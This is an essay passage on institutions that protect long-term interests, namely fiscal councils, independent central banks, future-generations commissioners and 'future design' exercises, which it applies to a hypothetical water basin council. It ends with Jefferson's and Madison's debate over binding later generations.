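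Much of the trouble came from the estimate of revenue from other taxes, which the panels don't produce. The finance ministry's budget office had expected a law against tax evasion to bring in 0.73% of GDP in 2026, but it has since cut that forecast to 0.12%, according to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026). The Consejo, Chile's independent fiscal council, has monitored the budget since 2019. It checks whether the ministry applies the budget rule's formula correctly, but it does not assess the ministry's methods for forecasting revenue.

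The fiscal council and dozens of economists warned quarter after quarter that revenue would fall short (O'Ryan, 2026, *Las numerosas alertas sobre los ingresos fiscales que desoyeron Marcel y Grau*). But the council can only recommend, as it reminded legislators at a hearing in October 2024 (Senado de Chile, 2024). Four months later, it called the 2024 budget miss extraordinary for a year without a crisis (Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, 2025, *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural*). The government's optimism may have been honest, and in 2022 the budget had come out far better than its target. Still, ministers could spend more as long as they believed the higher revenue forecast.

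The same thing could happen in the invented basin if an outside hydrologist forecasts the river's flow but the secretariat estimates how much water leak repairs will save. A council that wants to avoid restrictions can leave the river forecast alone and assume that the repairs will save 12% of demand when they will really save 2%. An outsider should therefore make every forecast that can change the decision, including the routine ones.

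Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has a stronger position because it writes the official forecast itself. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Bond prices fell sharply, and the government reversed most of the cuts within weeks. A 2024 law allows the OBR to publish an assessment of major measures even if ministers do not ask for one. The OBR's independence removes a motive for optimism, but its forecasts are still sometimes wrong. For years it expected productivity to grow faster than it did.

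Independent central banks go further, since they also make decisions. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason not to leave these decisions to governments. Companies and workers won't believe even a well-meaning government's promise of low inflation, because they know it will be tempted to break the promise once they have relied on it in setting wages. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Countries that strongly dislike inflation may also be more likely to make their central banks independent, so independence may explain only part of the lower inflation.

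A water council should be wary of copying central banks, which pursue a goal that the public can state in one number and check every month. The basin has no such number, because its members disagree about how to weigh farms, households and the wetland. It makes more sense for them to delegate the forecasting but still make the decision themselves.

### Bodies that speak for later generations

Some countries have appointed people to represent those who can't vote yet.

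| Body | Powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations that they must answer publicly, but cannot block decisions | Still at work |
| Finland: parliament's Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Responds to a government report on the future once a term, but rarely handles bills | Permanent since 2000 |
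| Hungary: ombudsman for future generations, 2008 to 2011 | Investigated complaints, demanded information and could take part in court cases | A deputy in the general ombudsman's office with weaker powers |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006 | Examined bills, demanded information and could ask for time to prepare an opinion | No new commissioner after 2006, and abolition in 2010 |

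In Wales, the first future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport. In 2019 the first minister rejected the road against the advice of the planning inspector. He gave its cost and the environmental damage as reasons and might have rejected it anyway, although the commissioner's supporters often cite the decision as a success. The law behind the office is also hard to enforce. When campaigners tried to use it against the closure of a school, a High Court judge found it too vague and aspirational to help them.

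Finland's committee has changed what politicians discuss more visibly than what they decide. Every government has to write a report about the long term, and members of parliament from all the main parties have to read it and reply. But it is hard to name laws that would be different without the committee.

The Hungarian ombudsman, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, dealt with hundreds of complaints, many about local pollution and building. People could bring him individual cases, which the Welsh office mostly doesn't handle. In Israel, the commission's right to ask for time mattered because a bill delayed near the end of a session may die. Members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and about an unelected official interfering with their work.

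The two bodies that could most easily obstruct a government lost their powers, while the two that mainly advise have lasted. These are only four cases, and Hungary reorganised all its specialised ombudsmen at the same time. Still, the pattern suggests that a representative of future generations with a veto may not last long enough to be useful.

The hypothetical council could let such a person require a written answer and one second vote, both within three days. At a forecast of 0.4, the delay would cost about 0.9 million. That is a small price if a second vote sometimes saves an aquifer, but the council should cap the number of second votes per season.

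### People who speak from 2060

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed a method called "future design", which researchers in Japan have tried with ordinary residents. Some participants imagine that they live decades from now and argue for what they would want today's people to have done.

*Negotiating with the Future* (Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) tested in the laboratory whether groups choose differently when one member speaks for those who come later. Groups of three chose between two payments, and the larger one reduced what the groups after them could earn. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the later groups.

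In 2015, the town of Yahaba had some groups of residents plan real policies as themselves and others plan as people living in 2060. The two sides then negotiated a common list of measures. Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019) report that more than half of the measures came from the groups speaking for 2060. The present-day groups had concentrated on current problems, such as the cost of medical care for children, while the 2060 groups were more willing to take on difficult long-term projects.

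People playing a role may say what they think the organisers want to hear, and these groups were small and did not have to raise the taxes for their plans. Residents who imagine 2060 also have no special knowledge of it. But the exercise can change which questions people ask, and it is easy enough for a council that meets monthly to try. Two of the nine members, taking turns, could open the debate on the seasonal plan as residents of 2060. They should write their own speeches, because a speech by the adviser system would mostly repeat the assumptions already in its forecast.

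### The objection to binding later voters

All these devices restrict what elected officials can do, and some also bind future officials. Thomas Jefferson objected to this in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and no generation has the right to bind the next, so every law should expire after 19 years. A council that fixes a discount rate or locks up a fund for 50 years takes a choice away from people who had no say in the decision. Those people may be richer than expected, have better technology, or want something else.

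Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and may fairly owe something for the benefits. He also thought that laws set to expire on a fixed date would leave everyone uncertain about their property as that date approached.

Another reply is that today's voters constrain later ones whatever they decide. If a council allows pumping until an aquifer is empty, later councils cannot refill it, whereas they could have repealed a limit on pumping in one evening. If the aim is to leave later voters free to choose, protecting what they could not restore seems to respect them more than promising never to pass lasting rules.

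This reply justifies only some restrictions. It supports protecting the aquifer, but offers little support for a 50-year crop plan, since later farmers can change crops themselves. It also leaves open who should pay. Saving water for 2060 may cost small farmers today more than it is worth to descendants who could be much better off, and those farmers are entitled to object.

The invented council can meet most of the objection by making long-term rules hard to break on impulse but possible to change. It might let a simple majority repeal the pumping limit if members publish an estimate of the effect on the aquifer and vote twice, once before an election and once after. Voters would have a say between the two votes, and members could not lift the limit and sell the water in the month before polling day.
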